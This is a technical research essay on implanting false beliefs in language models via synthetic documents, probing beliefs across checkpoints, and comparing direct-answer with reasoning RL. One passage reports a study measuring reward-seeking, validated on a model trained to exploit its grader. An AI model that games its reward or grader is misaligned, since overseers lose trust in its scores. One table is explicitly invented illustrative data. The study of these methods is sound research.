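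Challenges can also measure how readily a model defers to new evidence instead of what it believes. SDF models often gave up the implanted fact when a simulated web search returned a detailed text contradicting it, but the original model adopted the false facts about as readily when the search supported them. A fair challenge therefore adds no new evidence, or adds evidence for the fact in some runs and against it in others. The challenge tests did help detect role-play, since a model instructed to pretend a fact was true passed the direct questions but did poorly under scrutiny.

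### Fitting a truth probe

A model might go on representing a claim as false while answering as if it were true. Truth probes are an attempt to detect this. The experimenter collects true and false statements on unrelated subjects, runs the model on each and saves the residual-stream vector $h$ at the last token of some middle layer. Logistic regression then finds a direction $w$ and an offset $c$ such that

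$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The experimenter next applies the probe to a new statement, such as "People who recently changed jobs default more often". A rise in its output over training would point to a belief change.

Slocum and colleagues fitted a standard probe to 200 statements about which category a company, plant or other thing belongs to. They counted how often the probe labelled the implanted version of a fact true and the real version false. SDF models and prompted models both scored high on all but the most egregious facts, although the prompted models had often abandoned the facts when challenged. A standard probe can therefore label a claim true when the model has adopted it only for one conversation.

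A stricter version checks whether any direction distinguishes the false facts from true ones. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter model and added 20 subjects with no implanted facts. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these subjects, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for each subject. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the SDF events from after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. Slocum and colleagues treat such misses as a sign that the model genuinely believes the fact.

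When this adversarial probe does flag a falsehood, the result is harder to interpret, because the probe may partly be detecting oddness. The researchers broke the probe's direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features. Besides features for false statements, the probe relied on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents also contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

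### Carrying a probe from one checkpoint to the next

To follow a belief through training, researchers fit the probe on the starting model and apply the same $w$ and $c$ to later checkpoints (saved copies of the network). If a statement's vector moves from $h$ to $h'$, the score $w \cdot h + c$ changes by $w \cdot (h' - h)$, so only movement along $w$ affects it. The score may rise because the model has come to treat the statement as true, or because training has changed how the model represents truth in general.

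Suppose the direction that separates true from false rotates by an angle $\theta$, and the statements scatter equally in all directions. The old probe then keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation, or 87 percent for a rotation of 30 degrees. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured this with probes for harmful requests rather than truth. In four model families, SFT on a stronger model's reasoning rotated the direction by 30 to 35 degrees, and the developers' own instruction tuning rotated it by 17 to 34 degrees. The old probes still worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, changed by −0.011 to +0.027. After SFT on reasoning, they kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than the cosine predicts, perhaps because part of the rotation was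 in directions that don't affect their scores.

RL may disturb the geometry much less. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that the activations of RL checkpoints had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, which should make it easier to reuse a probe after RL. Beliefs could still have changed, because a few very large coordinates can dominate a raw cosine and hide changes in the others.

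Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. On prompts designed so that alarming words appear in both classes ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the text classifier. On independent prompts, the margin fell to as little as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A truth probe might similarly respond to how plausible a statement sounds. The claim that people in new jobs are more likely to default already sounds plausible, so the test needs false statements that sound equally plausible and a text-only classifier for comparison.

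Nutter and colleagues took several precautions of this kind. They fitted their truth probe on the original model, using 1,600 statements about translations, the sizes of numbers, cities and general facts. They kept only layers at least 40 percent of the way through the network where the probe reached an AUC of 0.95 on its own training data. That threshold is easy to meet, so they also trained on three of the subjects and tested on the fourth. The average AUC was 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama 3.3 70B, although the worst case for Qwen was 0.615. They then froze the probe and checked that it could still separate unrelated true and false statements at each checkpoint.

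Finally, they balanced the wording of the four statements about each entity. Two were affirmative ("exists in the real world") and two were negative ("is fictional"), and they scored the negative ones as $1 - P(\text{true})$. If fine-tuning adds 0.1 to the probe's output for every statement, the affirmative scores rise by 0.1, the negative scores fall by 0.1, and the average stays the same.

Training on false facts can also blur the model's general distinction between real and unreal things, and these checks help with that problem. Some of the models had trained on synthetic documents about an invented AI company. In Qwen3-14B, the probe's average score for real things was 30.0 percentage points higher than for made-up ones before SDF and 9.7 points higher afterwards. Most of the narrowing came from real things, whose score fell from 76 to 60 percent. The probe still worked on the unrelated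 plain statements, where its AUC fell only from 1.00 to about 0.98. The gap narrowed less, to 18.6 points, with a method called grafting. In grafting, the researchers trained on the documents before the model's chat training and then added the resulting weight change to the finished model. In the loan case, a higher reading for risk would be evidence of a belief change only if the readings for unrelated statements had not drifted by a similar amount.

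### Changing the activations

Interventions test whether the loan answer depends on the risk estimate that a probe finds. In activation patching, one runs the model on an applicant with ten years in the same job and saves the vector $h_A$ at some layer. One then runs it on a recent employee and replaces the vector at the same place, $h_B$, before the later layers do their work. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", it depended on something in that vector. To narrow this down to the risk estimate, one can replace only the component along the direction $u$ of a risk probe, scaled to length one:

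$$h_B' = h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

If fine-tuning changed the model's belief, this edit should change the loan answer and other answers about the applicant's risk. If the model learned only an answer mapping, the loan answer should barely change, because the model gets it from the starting date without using what was edited.

The edit can change the answer without changing the model's estimate of risk. Near the last layers, for example, moving along $u$ might only make the word "yes" more likely. The experimenter can check for this by asking whether the applicant is likely to miss payments, because the answer should be "no" if the edit lowered the estimated risk. An edit can also fail to change an answer that does depend on the estimate, if the network holds the same estimate in several places and the experimenter changes only one.

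Another mistake is to confuse belief with salience, which is how readily the model brings up a subject. Slocum and colleagues measured the average change in a small model's activations on unrelated web text after a basic form of SDF. When they added more of this change to the trained model's activations, it produced text resembling the synthetic documents. So the training had left a strong bias towards the subject, but a model can have such a bias without treating the fact as true.

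One can also intervene on the belief itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used SDF to test whether a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, the system that scores its output. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards a coding style $f$ and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. A second copy trained on the reverse. The measure is

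$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ and $D$ stand for what the grader and the other authority prefer. To validate the measure, they applied it to models with known tendencies. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its scoring, the gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified version.

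The same idea would work for the loan model. One copy would train on documents in which recent employees often default, and the other on documents in which they rarely do. If the loan answer comes from an answer mapping, both copies should keep answering "no" for recent employees. But they could also give the same answer because the documents failed to change their beliefs, so the experimenter has to check that separately.

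### Crossing the training format with the test format

To test whether an output limit makes a difference, an experimenter needs to train at least two copies of a network, one by direct-answer RL and one by reasoning RL, then test both copies and the original with and without written reasoning. No-think mode would not be strict enough for the short-output condition, because hybrid models can still reason at length in it.

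Let $Y(a, b)$ be a score, where $a$ is the training (0 for none, S for short outputs, L for long) and $b$ is the test format (S or L). The part of the short-trained copy's gain that depends on the test format is

$$I_S = \big[Y(S,S) - Y(0,S)\big] - \big[Y(S,L) - Y(0,L)\big]$$

A value near zero means that the gain carries over fully to answers with reasoning.

The two copies may differ for reasons other than the output limit, so the experimenter has to match them. The questions, their order and the number of updates are easy to match, but an update on 500-token responses is not equivalent to one on single tokens, and the share of groups that give no signal may differ between the formats. Final accuracy will rarely match by itself. Nutter and colleagues had this problem when they compared grafting with SDF on the finished model, because SDF installed five false facts more strongly (92.8 compared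 with 81.8). They repeated the comparison with an earlier SDF checkpoint that scored 84.2. It still did much worse than the grafted model on tests of capability (66.3 compared with 78.1), so stronger belief could not explain the difference.

Distance from the starting model matters because a model that has changed more overall has had more opportunity to change its beliefs. One can measure it on a fixed set of $N$ unrelated texts $x_i$ as

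$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. The texts have to be the same for both copies, since their own responses differ in length. No single pair of checkpoints is likely to match on updates, accuracy and $D$ together. A practical solution is to save many checkpoints, compare the copies once at equal updates and once at equal accuracy, and report $D$ each time.

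Training two more copies of the model would show whether the tests work on it. One copy would learn through SDF that recent employees are bad risks, which should change its beliefs. The other would learn through direct-answer RL to follow an arbitrary code on the application form, which should produce an answer mapping.

The following results for the short-trained copy are invented. Each cell shows a value before and after training, for applicants who recently started a job. The first four rows are percentages, and the last row shows how many percentage points the loan answer changes when the experimenter edits the internal risk estimate.

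| Measure (invented data) | Answer mapping | Belief change | Reactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to the loan, bare answer | 35 → 85 | 35 → 85 | 35 → 85 |
| "No" to the loan, after reasoning | 40 → 48 | 40 → 80 | 78 → 84 |
| "Yes" to "likely to miss payments?", bare answer | 38 → 20 | 38 → 82 | 38 → 80 |
| Probe's estimate of risk, no loan mentioned | 40 → 41 | 40 → 72 | 74 → 75 |
| Effect of editing the risk estimate | 40 → 9 | 40 → 42 | 8 → 45 |

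The first row, which a bank would normally measure, is identical in all three cases. Using the first two rows, $I_S$ is 50 − 8 = 42 points under answer mapping, 50 − 40 = 10 under belief change and 50 − 6 = 44 under reactivation. The formula therefore distinguishes belief change from the other two accounts but barely separates those two. The original model's results separate them, because under reactivation that model already answered "no" 78 percent of the time when it could reason, and the probe already found a high risk. Training then made the bare answer depend on that risk estimate, as the last row shows.

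The long-trained copy needs the same measurements, with the probe applied before the model writes any reasoning. Suppose it answers "no" 86 percent of the time after reasoning and 41 percent without, and the probe's estimate of risk has only moved from 40 to 42. It would then have learned a procedure that it carries out in writing, and its longer outputs would have changed its beliefs no more than bare answers do under answer mapping. If the estimate had instead risen to 70, while in a matched short-trained copy it stayed at 41, that would be good evidence that the output limit had prevented a belief change.

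## Rewarding only the answer compared with rewarding reasoning and answer

Li and colleagues came closest to training the two matched copies needed to test output limits. They trained one copy of a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with direct-answer RL and another with reasoning RL, using the same questions and training settings. They measured accuracy and the size of the weight changes, but not beliefs.

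### The same questions with two output formats

The main experiments applied GRPO to Qwen2-VL models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, without SFT first. The direct copy received the exact-match reward described earlier, and the reasoning copy received separate rewards for its format and its answer.

For spatial questions, such as how many rugs a photo shows or which object is closer, the models were trained on the SAT dataset and tested on a different one, CVBench. For puzzles, they were trained on 6,500 generated visual patterns and tested on PuzzleVQA, which has the same kind of patterns. For mathematics with diagrams, they were tested on MathVista and the harder MathVision. For image classification, they were given four examples of each class and chose a name from a list. The table gives accuracy in percent, with classification averaged over the four datasets on which Li and colleagues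 tested both model sizes.

| Test | 2B, direct | 2B, reasoning | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 76.76 | 70.36 | 80.67 | 80.36 |
| PuzzleVQA | 70.85 | 52.50 | 80.65 | 66.60 |
| Classification | 78.91 | 71.55 | 81.93 | 77.29 |
| MathVista | 48.80 | 44.90 | 59.10 | 64.60 |
| MathVision | 13.49 | 16.45 | 18.09 | 21.71 |

Direct-answer RL also took much less time to train. On the spatial questions, training the 2B model took 139 minutes, compared with 599 minutes for reasoning RL.

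Mathematics at 7B is the clearest exception to the direct copy's lead. On word problems, which usually need several calculations in a row, the reasoning copy scored 68.28 and the direct copy 56.45. On questions about textbook material, both scored 65.19. This pattern fits the theory of what a model can compute in one pass. The reasoning copy's lead might have been larger without the 512-token cap on its responses. The MathVision results are less reliable because the gap at 7B is about 11 questions, on a test that probably had 304, since all the scores are multiples of 1/304.

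The small model seems to have had little to gain from reasoning because it reasoned badly. Its thinking tags often contained only the answer or a sentence naming the class in the photo. In classification, the reasoning copy's reward rose sharply at the same training steps where its responses abruptly became shorter. Li and colleagues also trained models that could earn the full reward with either format. The 2B model ended up answering directly on every test. The 7B model reasoned about mathematics and nearly all spatial questions but answered puzzles directly, and its PuzzleVQA score of 85.05 was higher than with either fixed format. These results roughly match Hanna and Corrado's theorem, which predicts that RL should keep reasoning only where it already helps.

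### Transfer to new classes and new datasets

If direct-answer RL only taught the model which label goes with which training image, the gains should disappear on classes it never trained on. Li and colleagues split the classes of 11 image datasets into two groups, trained the 2B model on one group and tested it on both.

| Average over 11 datasets | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.10 | 66.27 |
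| SFT on labels | 67.40 | 70.73 |
| Reasoning RL | 81.17 | 79.15 |
| Direct-answer RL | 83.42 | 81.88 |

The direct copy gained 21.3 points on the trained classes and 15.6 on the new ones, so about 73 percent of the gain carried over, compared with 68 percent for the reasoning copy. Pure memorization can't explain the gains on the new classes, and the short format didn't make the learning narrower on this test.

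Part of the gain may still come from learning how to answer rather than from recognizing images better. The question listed the possible class names, and a response counted as correct only if it contained the right one. A model that recognized a car but described it in its own words therefore failed, and training on any set of cars may have taught it to copy a name from the list. On new car classes, accuracy rose from 33 percent in the original model to 87 percent after direct-answer RL. SFT on bare labels also raised it to 70 percent, even though SFT did poorly on several other datasets. I therefore suspect much of the improvement on cars came from learning how to respond.

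Training on one whole dataset also raised accuracy on most of the others, in both formats. There were exceptions, such as a model that got worse at naming pet breeds after training on satellite images. The direct copies transferred better except on the pet and aircraft datasets. The reasoning copies often did better on other datasets when Li and colleagues told them to answer immediately, but always did worse on the one they had trained on.

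The puzzle results are less encouraging. Li and colleagues used AlgoPuzzleVQA, whose puzzles call for algorithms instead of pattern completion, as an out-of-distribution test, meaning one unlike the training data. At 7B, the direct copy's lead shrank from 14 points on PuzzleVQA to less than 5 on AlgoPuzzleVQA (29.39 against 24.78). With the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the direct copy led by 86.45 to 77.10 on PuzzleVQA but trailed by 26.11 to 27.72 on AlgoPuzzleVQA. The AlgoPuzzleVQA scores are all low, and without the original model's score, one can't tell whether either format taught anything that carried over.

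The results were similar when the models had to locate an object from a verbal description. After 600 steps, the direct-answer model scored slightly higher than the reasoning model on the main in-distribution test, 90.83 to 90.55. On LISA-Grounding, an out-of-distribution test, it scored lower at every checkpoint and finished at 61.76, against 63.14 for the reasoning model. Direct-answer RL still transferred much better than SFT, which finished at 54.82.

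### Worse learning or overthinking?

Where the direct copy does better, the reasoning copy may have learned less from the same questions, or it may have learned just as much but had its reasoning during the test lead it away from the right answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Li and colleagues put an empty thinking tag at the start of the trained reasoning copy's response, so that it would answer without reasoning first.

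| Test | Reasoning copy, reasoning | Reasoning copy, empty tag | Direct copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench, 2B | 70.36 | 71.72 | 76.76 |
| PuzzleVQA, 2B | 52.50 | 62.90 | 70.85 |
| MathVista, 2B | 44.90 | 41.90 | 48.80 |
| CVBench, 7B | 80.36 | 81.62 | 80.67 |
| PuzzleVQA, 7B | 66.60 | 76.85 | 80.65 |
| MathVista, 7B | 64.60 | 61.20 | 59.10 |

For the 2B model on PuzzleVQA, the direct copy scored 18.35 points higher than the reasoning copy. Giving the reasoning copy an empty tag recovered 10.40 of those points, so overthinking accounts for a little over half of the gap and a difference in learning accounts for the rest. On CVBench, the tag recovered only 1.36 of 6.40 points, so most of that gap comes from learning. Li and colleagues conclude that direct-answer RL both improves learning and avoids overthinking. That is a fair reading of the 2B results, but at 7B the reasoning copy with an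 empty tag did slightly better on CVBench than the direct copy, so that test shows no sign that the reasoning copy had learned less.

In the last row of the table, the 7B reasoning copy, tested with an empty tag, beat the direct copy at mathematics, by 61.20 to 59.10 on MathVista and by 22.04 to 18.09 on MathVision. Reasoning RL may therefore have improved the model's quick answers more than direct-answer RL did, even though direct-answer RL trained only quick answers. This follows only if the reasoning copy's answers were quick, which an empty tag doesn't guarantee. The comparison also doesn't include the direct copy tested with written reasoning, so one cannot calculate how much of the direct copy's gain depends on the test format.

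The effect of the tag varies with the task. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports the same manipulation on a model trained with reasoning RL to classify scanned documents by type. Removing the reasoning did not discernibly change accuracy.

In the other diagnostic variant, the model answered first and then gave a brief explanation, so the explanation could not affect the answer. On spatial questions and puzzles, this variant learned faster than ordinary reasoning RL and ended up more accurate. The 2B model reached 73.65 on CVBench and 64.70 on PuzzleVQA, above the reasoning copy and below the direct copy on both. Putting the reasoning before the answer therefore seems to slow learning on these tasks. One plausible reason is that the answer then varies with whatever reasoning the model happened to write, which makes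 the reward a noisier signal about the image. Explaining afterwards still led to lower accuracy than answering directly, perhaps because the answer was a smaller part of what each update reinforced.

The 7B answer-first copy scored 62.00 on MathVista, about halfway between the direct and reasoning copies, and 21.71 on MathVision, the same as the reasoning copy. Neither it nor the direct copy had a worked solution to draw on when answering, but it scored higher, so some of the direct copy's weakness in mathematics must come from training. Learning to write explanations might improve the representations the model also uses to answer, but I wouldn't put much weight on that, given a single run and a difference of a few dozen questions.

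Even when the model reasoned first, its answer sometimes didn't follow from its reasoning. In one response, the 7B model reasoned that a living room had two rugs and then answered, correctly, that it had one. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the answer implied by each piece of reasoning. When the implied and final answers differed, the final answer was right much more often. The reward checked only the final answer, and the model had apparently kept the ability to answer from the image without relying on its written reasoning.

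### Tasks that need the written steps

Leaving out the reasoning reduced accuracy more in phone navigation. In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to choose the next action in Android tasks from a screenshot and an instruction. After GRPO, the model chose correctly 58 percent of the time without reasoning, using an average of 29 tokens per step, and 74 percent of the time with reasoning, using 88. With SFT alone, it chose correctly 39 percent of the time without reasoning and 67 percent with it.

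These percentages appear to count only the type of action, such as a tap or a scroll. For SFT, Wang and colleagues also report how often the whole action was right, including where to tap, and by that measure reasoning raised accuracy only from 11 to 12 percent. The reasoning version of GRPO followed an SFT stage on annotated explanations of each action, so some of its 16-point lead may come from information in those annotations. The model didn't need to reason at every step. When Wang and colleagues blanked out half the explanations during SFT and used GRPO to train the model when to reason, it still scored 74 percent with about a quarter of the text.

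*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is the text-only comparison closest to Li and colleagues' study, with several of the same authors and a similar design. It used Qwen2.5 models trained on questions about what the characters in a story know, want and feel, and averaged results over three runs. On the OpenToM dataset, the 7B model scored 46.43 before training, 78.71 after direct-answer RL and 89.14 after reasoning RL. The gap was even wider at 3B, with 60.14 after direct-answer RL and 83.00 after reasoning RL. Small models therefore don't always do better without reasoning, although the visual tasks might have suggested that they do. On a set of conversations, the two trained 7B models differed by only about 3 points.

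More than half of the 10-point gap on OpenToM at 7B comes from one of its seven question types, which asks about a character's attitude. In a typical story, Matthew loves bananas and someone then moves them out of his reach. On these questions, direct-answer RL left accuracy at 36 percent, where it had started, while reasoning RL raised it to 76. SFT also trained the model to give bare answers, and it reached 65 percent, so the model can learn to answer most of these questions in a single pass through the network, without writing out any reasoning. Direct-answer RL didn't learn to do this, presumably because the answers it sampled gave it too little signal to learn from, whereas SFT supplied the right answer every time.

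A short output can also contain all the steps that matter. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, trained a 7B model to solve mazes, first by SFT on different styles of reasoning and then by RL. Some styles described the route in words or drew it on the image, while the tersest listed only the sequence of squares. All styles reached full accuracy on the training mazes, but the tersest transferred best to larger ones, including 10 × 10 mazes after training on sizes from 4 × 4 to 9 × 9. The list of squares is still a worked solution, because the model can use it to track its position before choosing the next move. An exact-match reward for, say, the length of the path would have removed that record of its position.

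Du and colleagues did use bare answers in a test on finding small details in photographs. Direct-answer RL raised accuracy from 72.25 to 85.86, while RL that let the model crop and re-examine the image raised it to 83.25. This pattern agrees with *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that adding a reward for thinking more helped on complicated visual tasks and hurt on simple ones. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) reports a similar result on a text-only task. In a small test on predicting a chemical property, a 4-billion-parameter model did worse after RL with reasoning than after RL without it.

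### What can transfer without being new

A model that improves on questions outside its training set may only have become better at using what it already knew, rather than having learned something general about the subject. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) make a strong case for this explanation in direct-answer RL on factual questions. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia and similar questions without reasoning, and removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set. On the Natural Questions dataset, accuracy rose from 30 to 46 percent for Llama, from 23 to 37 for OLMo and from 21 to 34 for Qwen. Training on one dataset also improved accuracy on others, except when the training or test dataset was SimpleQA, on which the models had hardly ever been right before training.

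The reward contained no information about the test facts, so the models must already have had those facts in some form. Yang and colleagues checked this by drawing 128 answers to each test question from the original model, then looking at the questions that its most likely answer got wrong. The trained model answered about 52 percent of these questions correctly when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been right, and 6 to 13 percent when none had been. With 256 attempts per question, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones. RL had mainly made unlikely correct answers the most likely ones, which is almost purely reactivation.

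The training questions that contributed most were those the model seemed unable to answer. Questions it never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18 percent of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83 percent of the gain from training on all the data. Over many rounds of sampling, the model occasionally produced a right answer, and GRPO reinforced it. This suggests that the dead zone described earlier is smaller than it appears from a single group of samples, at least for factual questions.

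How the reward judged answers also mattered. In the main experiments, another model judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. When Yang and colleagues required an exact match instead, Llama rose only from 30 to 32 percent on Natural Questions. A strict output limit can therefore fail because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem in classification by listing the class names, but it may have held back their direct copy on open-ended mathematics. Yang and colleagues didn't test reasoning RL, so their experiments don't show whether longer outputs would have recovered more facts, or different ones.

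The same argument applies to Li and colleagues' new image classes. Rewards for naming some cars contain no information about what other cars are called, so the model must have learned those names earlier or taken them from the list. In the bank's case, success on a different lender's forms would show that the model had learned more than the quirks of one form, but not that its assessment of recent employees had changed.

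Reasoning RL doesn't guarantee deeper learning either. Zhong and colleagues deliberately trained on ExploreToM, a set of stories with a shortcut that gives the right answer without reasoning about the characters. In a similar dataset, Hi-ToM, the answer is nearly always where the object was when a particular character left the room. The 7B model scored 96.1 on ExploreToM after direct-answer RL and 94.3 after reasoning RL. On Hi-ToM, it scored 34.0 and 35.3, down from 43.6 before any training. With both formats, the model had evidently learned a way of mapping stories to answers that hurt its performance elsewhere. A judge model also rated the trained model's written reasoning below what the original model wrote when asked to reason.

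### Inside the direct-trained model

Li and colleagues compared the weights of their 2B models before and after training. In mathematics, direct-answer RL changed the weights more than reasoning RL did, with an average-style score of 0.93 against 0.74 in the language part of the network and 0.73 against 0.42 in the part that processes images. On the spatial questions, the two formats changed the weights by almost the same amount. The changes were largest in the early and middle layers under direct-answer RL, but grew towards the last layers under reasoning RL. They interpret this as a sign that direct-answer RL reshaped the model's low-level features so that a shallow computation could produce the answer. The location of the changes shows that training on a one-word answer affects more than the end of the network, but the size of a weight change doesn't show what the model now represents.

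In *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, He, Tan and Peng (2026) used Li and colleagues' direct-answer method to train models to classify plants and animals. They then trained linear classifiers to identify 100 plant species from the last layer's residual stream. Using vectors averaged over the image, the classifiers were 85.0 percent accurate before RL and 84.4 percent after it. Using the vector at the final image token, accuracy rose from 13.3 to 14.4 percent. With 1,000 test images, these are differences of 6 and 11 images.

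Meanwhile, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about plant species rose slightly, from 30.2 to 32.0 percent for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 39.7 to 44.4 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model. Better answers with no more species information in the image vectors would fit either an answer mapping or reactivation. The probe could have missed a change elsewhere in the network, and recognizing a plant is quite different from believing a claim. But the probe could detect added species information, since its accuracy at the final image token rose to 18.3 percent when the researchers added a training term that pulled the model's internal vectors towards those of a specialized biology model.

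## When training without a thinking block brings reasoning back

No-think mode, unlike an exact-match reward, leaves a model free to reason in writing after the empty thinking block. Zhu and colleagues studied RL under this nominal limit and concluded that their models improved largely by returning to the reasoning they use in think mode, an effect they call thinking leakage.

Training without a thinking block can bring reasoning back because a hybrid model uses the same weights in its thinking and non-thinking modes. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* explains that Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking responses, and that the smaller models learned both modes from the largest ones.

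### Longer answers and higher scores

Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics questions, always in no-think mode. They tested the models on the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per response. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43.

Training capped responses at about 8,000 tokens for the 8B model and 16,000 for the two smaller models. The 8B model's responses averaged only 2,700 tokens at the start, so the average could almost triple before reaching the cap. Late in training, up to 14 percent of its responses reached the cap, which probably limited their growth a little. For the smaller models, the figure never exceeded 3 percent.

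| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 84% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 94% |
| Shift along the think direction | 0 → 0.21 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.56 |

Reflection words include "wait" and "alternatively". To calculate the think win rate, Zhu and colleagues used the original model as a fixed judge. They scored each response by how much more probable its text is under the original model when the thinking block is open than when it is empty. The win rate is the chance that a response from the trained model scores higher than one the original model generated in no-think mode.

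The trained models still fell well short of the original models in think mode. In that mode, the original models wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per response, including about 120 to 130 reflection words, and their accuracies were 0.43, 0.69 and 0.74, in order of size.

### How far the activations moved

A model that writes different text will have different activations, whatever else has changed. Zhu and colleagues therefore had the original and trained models read the same text, a fixed set of no-think responses by the original model. Let $\bar h(\pi, p, y)$ be the average residual-stream vector at a middle layer when model $\pi$ reads text $y$ after prompt $p$. With $\pi_0$ for the original model, $\pi_{RL}$ for the trained one, and $p_T$ and $p_N$ for the think and no-think prompts, they computed

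$$v = \bar h(\pi_0, p_T, y) - \bar h(\pi_0, p_N, y), \qquad \delta = \bar h(\pi_{RL}, p_N, y) - \bar h(\pi_0, p_N, y)$$

The first vector, $v$, is the think direction: the change in the original model's activations when the prompt opens a thinking block instead of closing it. The second, $\delta$, is the change due to RL. The shift along the think direction is

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

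A value of 0 means that RL did not move the activations along $v$, and 1 means that it moved them as far along $v$ as switching to think mode does. In the 8B model, RL moved them a little over half that distance (0.56).

The 56 percent is the length of the part of $\delta$ along $v$ relative to the length of $v$, not the share of the change that was towards think mode. The part of $\delta$ orthogonal to $v$ was slightly longer, at $0.58\|v\|$. The whole change was therefore $\sqrt{0.56^2 + 0.58^2} = 0.81$ times as long as $v$, and the cosine between $\delta$ and $v$ was 0.70. The orthogonal part could be new problem-solving, a change of style, or features of think mode that a single average direction misses.

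The weight changes produced this shift indirectly. Over 99 percent of it came from the original weights working on altered inputs, and the shift along $v$ first appeared around layers 12 to 14 of 36. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the part of the weight update that writes directly to the activations that separate the two modes, accuracy barely changed (0.435 compared with 0.431). They don't count this as evidence for leakage, because any small update that spreads through a large network would behave similarly. The result is still a good reason not to infer what a model represents from where its weights changed.

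### Testing whether the shift causes the gain

RL might have taught the models new methods that merely resemble thinking. Zhu and colleagues tested this with three interventions. The first exaggerated the weight change from training, $\Delta W$, by running the model with weights $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$, where $W_0$ is the original weights and $c$ is greater than 1. For the 8B model, accuracy rose from 0.43 at $c = 1$ to 0.69 at $c = 2$ and 0.72 at $c = 3$, then fell to 0.42 at $c = 5$. It never exceeded the 0.74 that the original model scores in think mode.

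The scaled models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed it and the reward didn't depend on it. The original model never wrote the marker in 1,260 no-think responses, but the model scaled to $c = 3$ wrote it in 51 percent of its responses. Across all the scaled models, the marker's median position was 91 percent of the way through the response, compared with 92 percent in think mode. This is hard to explain unless the update points towards think mode itself.

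The ceiling at 0.74 is weaker evidence. At $c = 3$, 18 percent of responses ran out of tokens, so the token limit may have kept accuracy down. With only 180 responses per setting, 0.72 and 0.74 are too close to tell apart. Zhu and colleagues also explored the scaling factors on the same problems.

The second intervention was activation patching between the two 8B models. At each layer, Zhu and colleagues built a "think subspace" of eight directions from the original model alone: the average difference between the modes, plus the seven directions that captured most of the remaining variation in that difference. While one model generated a response, the other processed the same tokens, and its values replaced the first model's within the subspace:

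$$h \leftarrow h + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{other}} - h)$$

The columns of $Q$ are the eight directions. The replacement took place at every token and at every layer except the last. The table gives the number of correct responses out of 180, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| What was exchanged | Trained model with original values | Share of gain removed | Original model with trained values | Share of gain transferred |
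|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74 | – | 34 | – |
| Think subspace | 44 | 75% | 54 | 50% |
| Eight directions of greatest variance | 65 | 22% | 44 | 25% |
| Eight random directions | 75 | −3% | 38 | 10% |
| Think direction only | 65 | 22% | not tested | – |

The removal result is strong, because removing the think subspace reduced the trained model's correct responses by 30, while removing the high-variance control reduced them by only 9. Zhu and colleagues had specified this comparison in advance. The transfer result is less certain, since only ten responses separate the think subspace from the same control. The single think direction did no better than that control, so $\alpha$ is a convenient index of the shift, but most of the gain depends on more than that one direction.

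The third intervention tested which parts of the network react to the empty block. Each attention layer has several heads, which draw on earlier tokens independently. The two prompts differ only in the four tokens of the empty block, so any effect of that block on the response has to pass through attention. About 90 percent of heads put less than 1 percent of their attention on the block, and only five to seven heads per model put 10 percent or more. Cutting off this attention in the 5 percent of heads that attend to the block most moved the original 8B model to $\alpha = 0.78$, while doing so in random heads gave 0.03.

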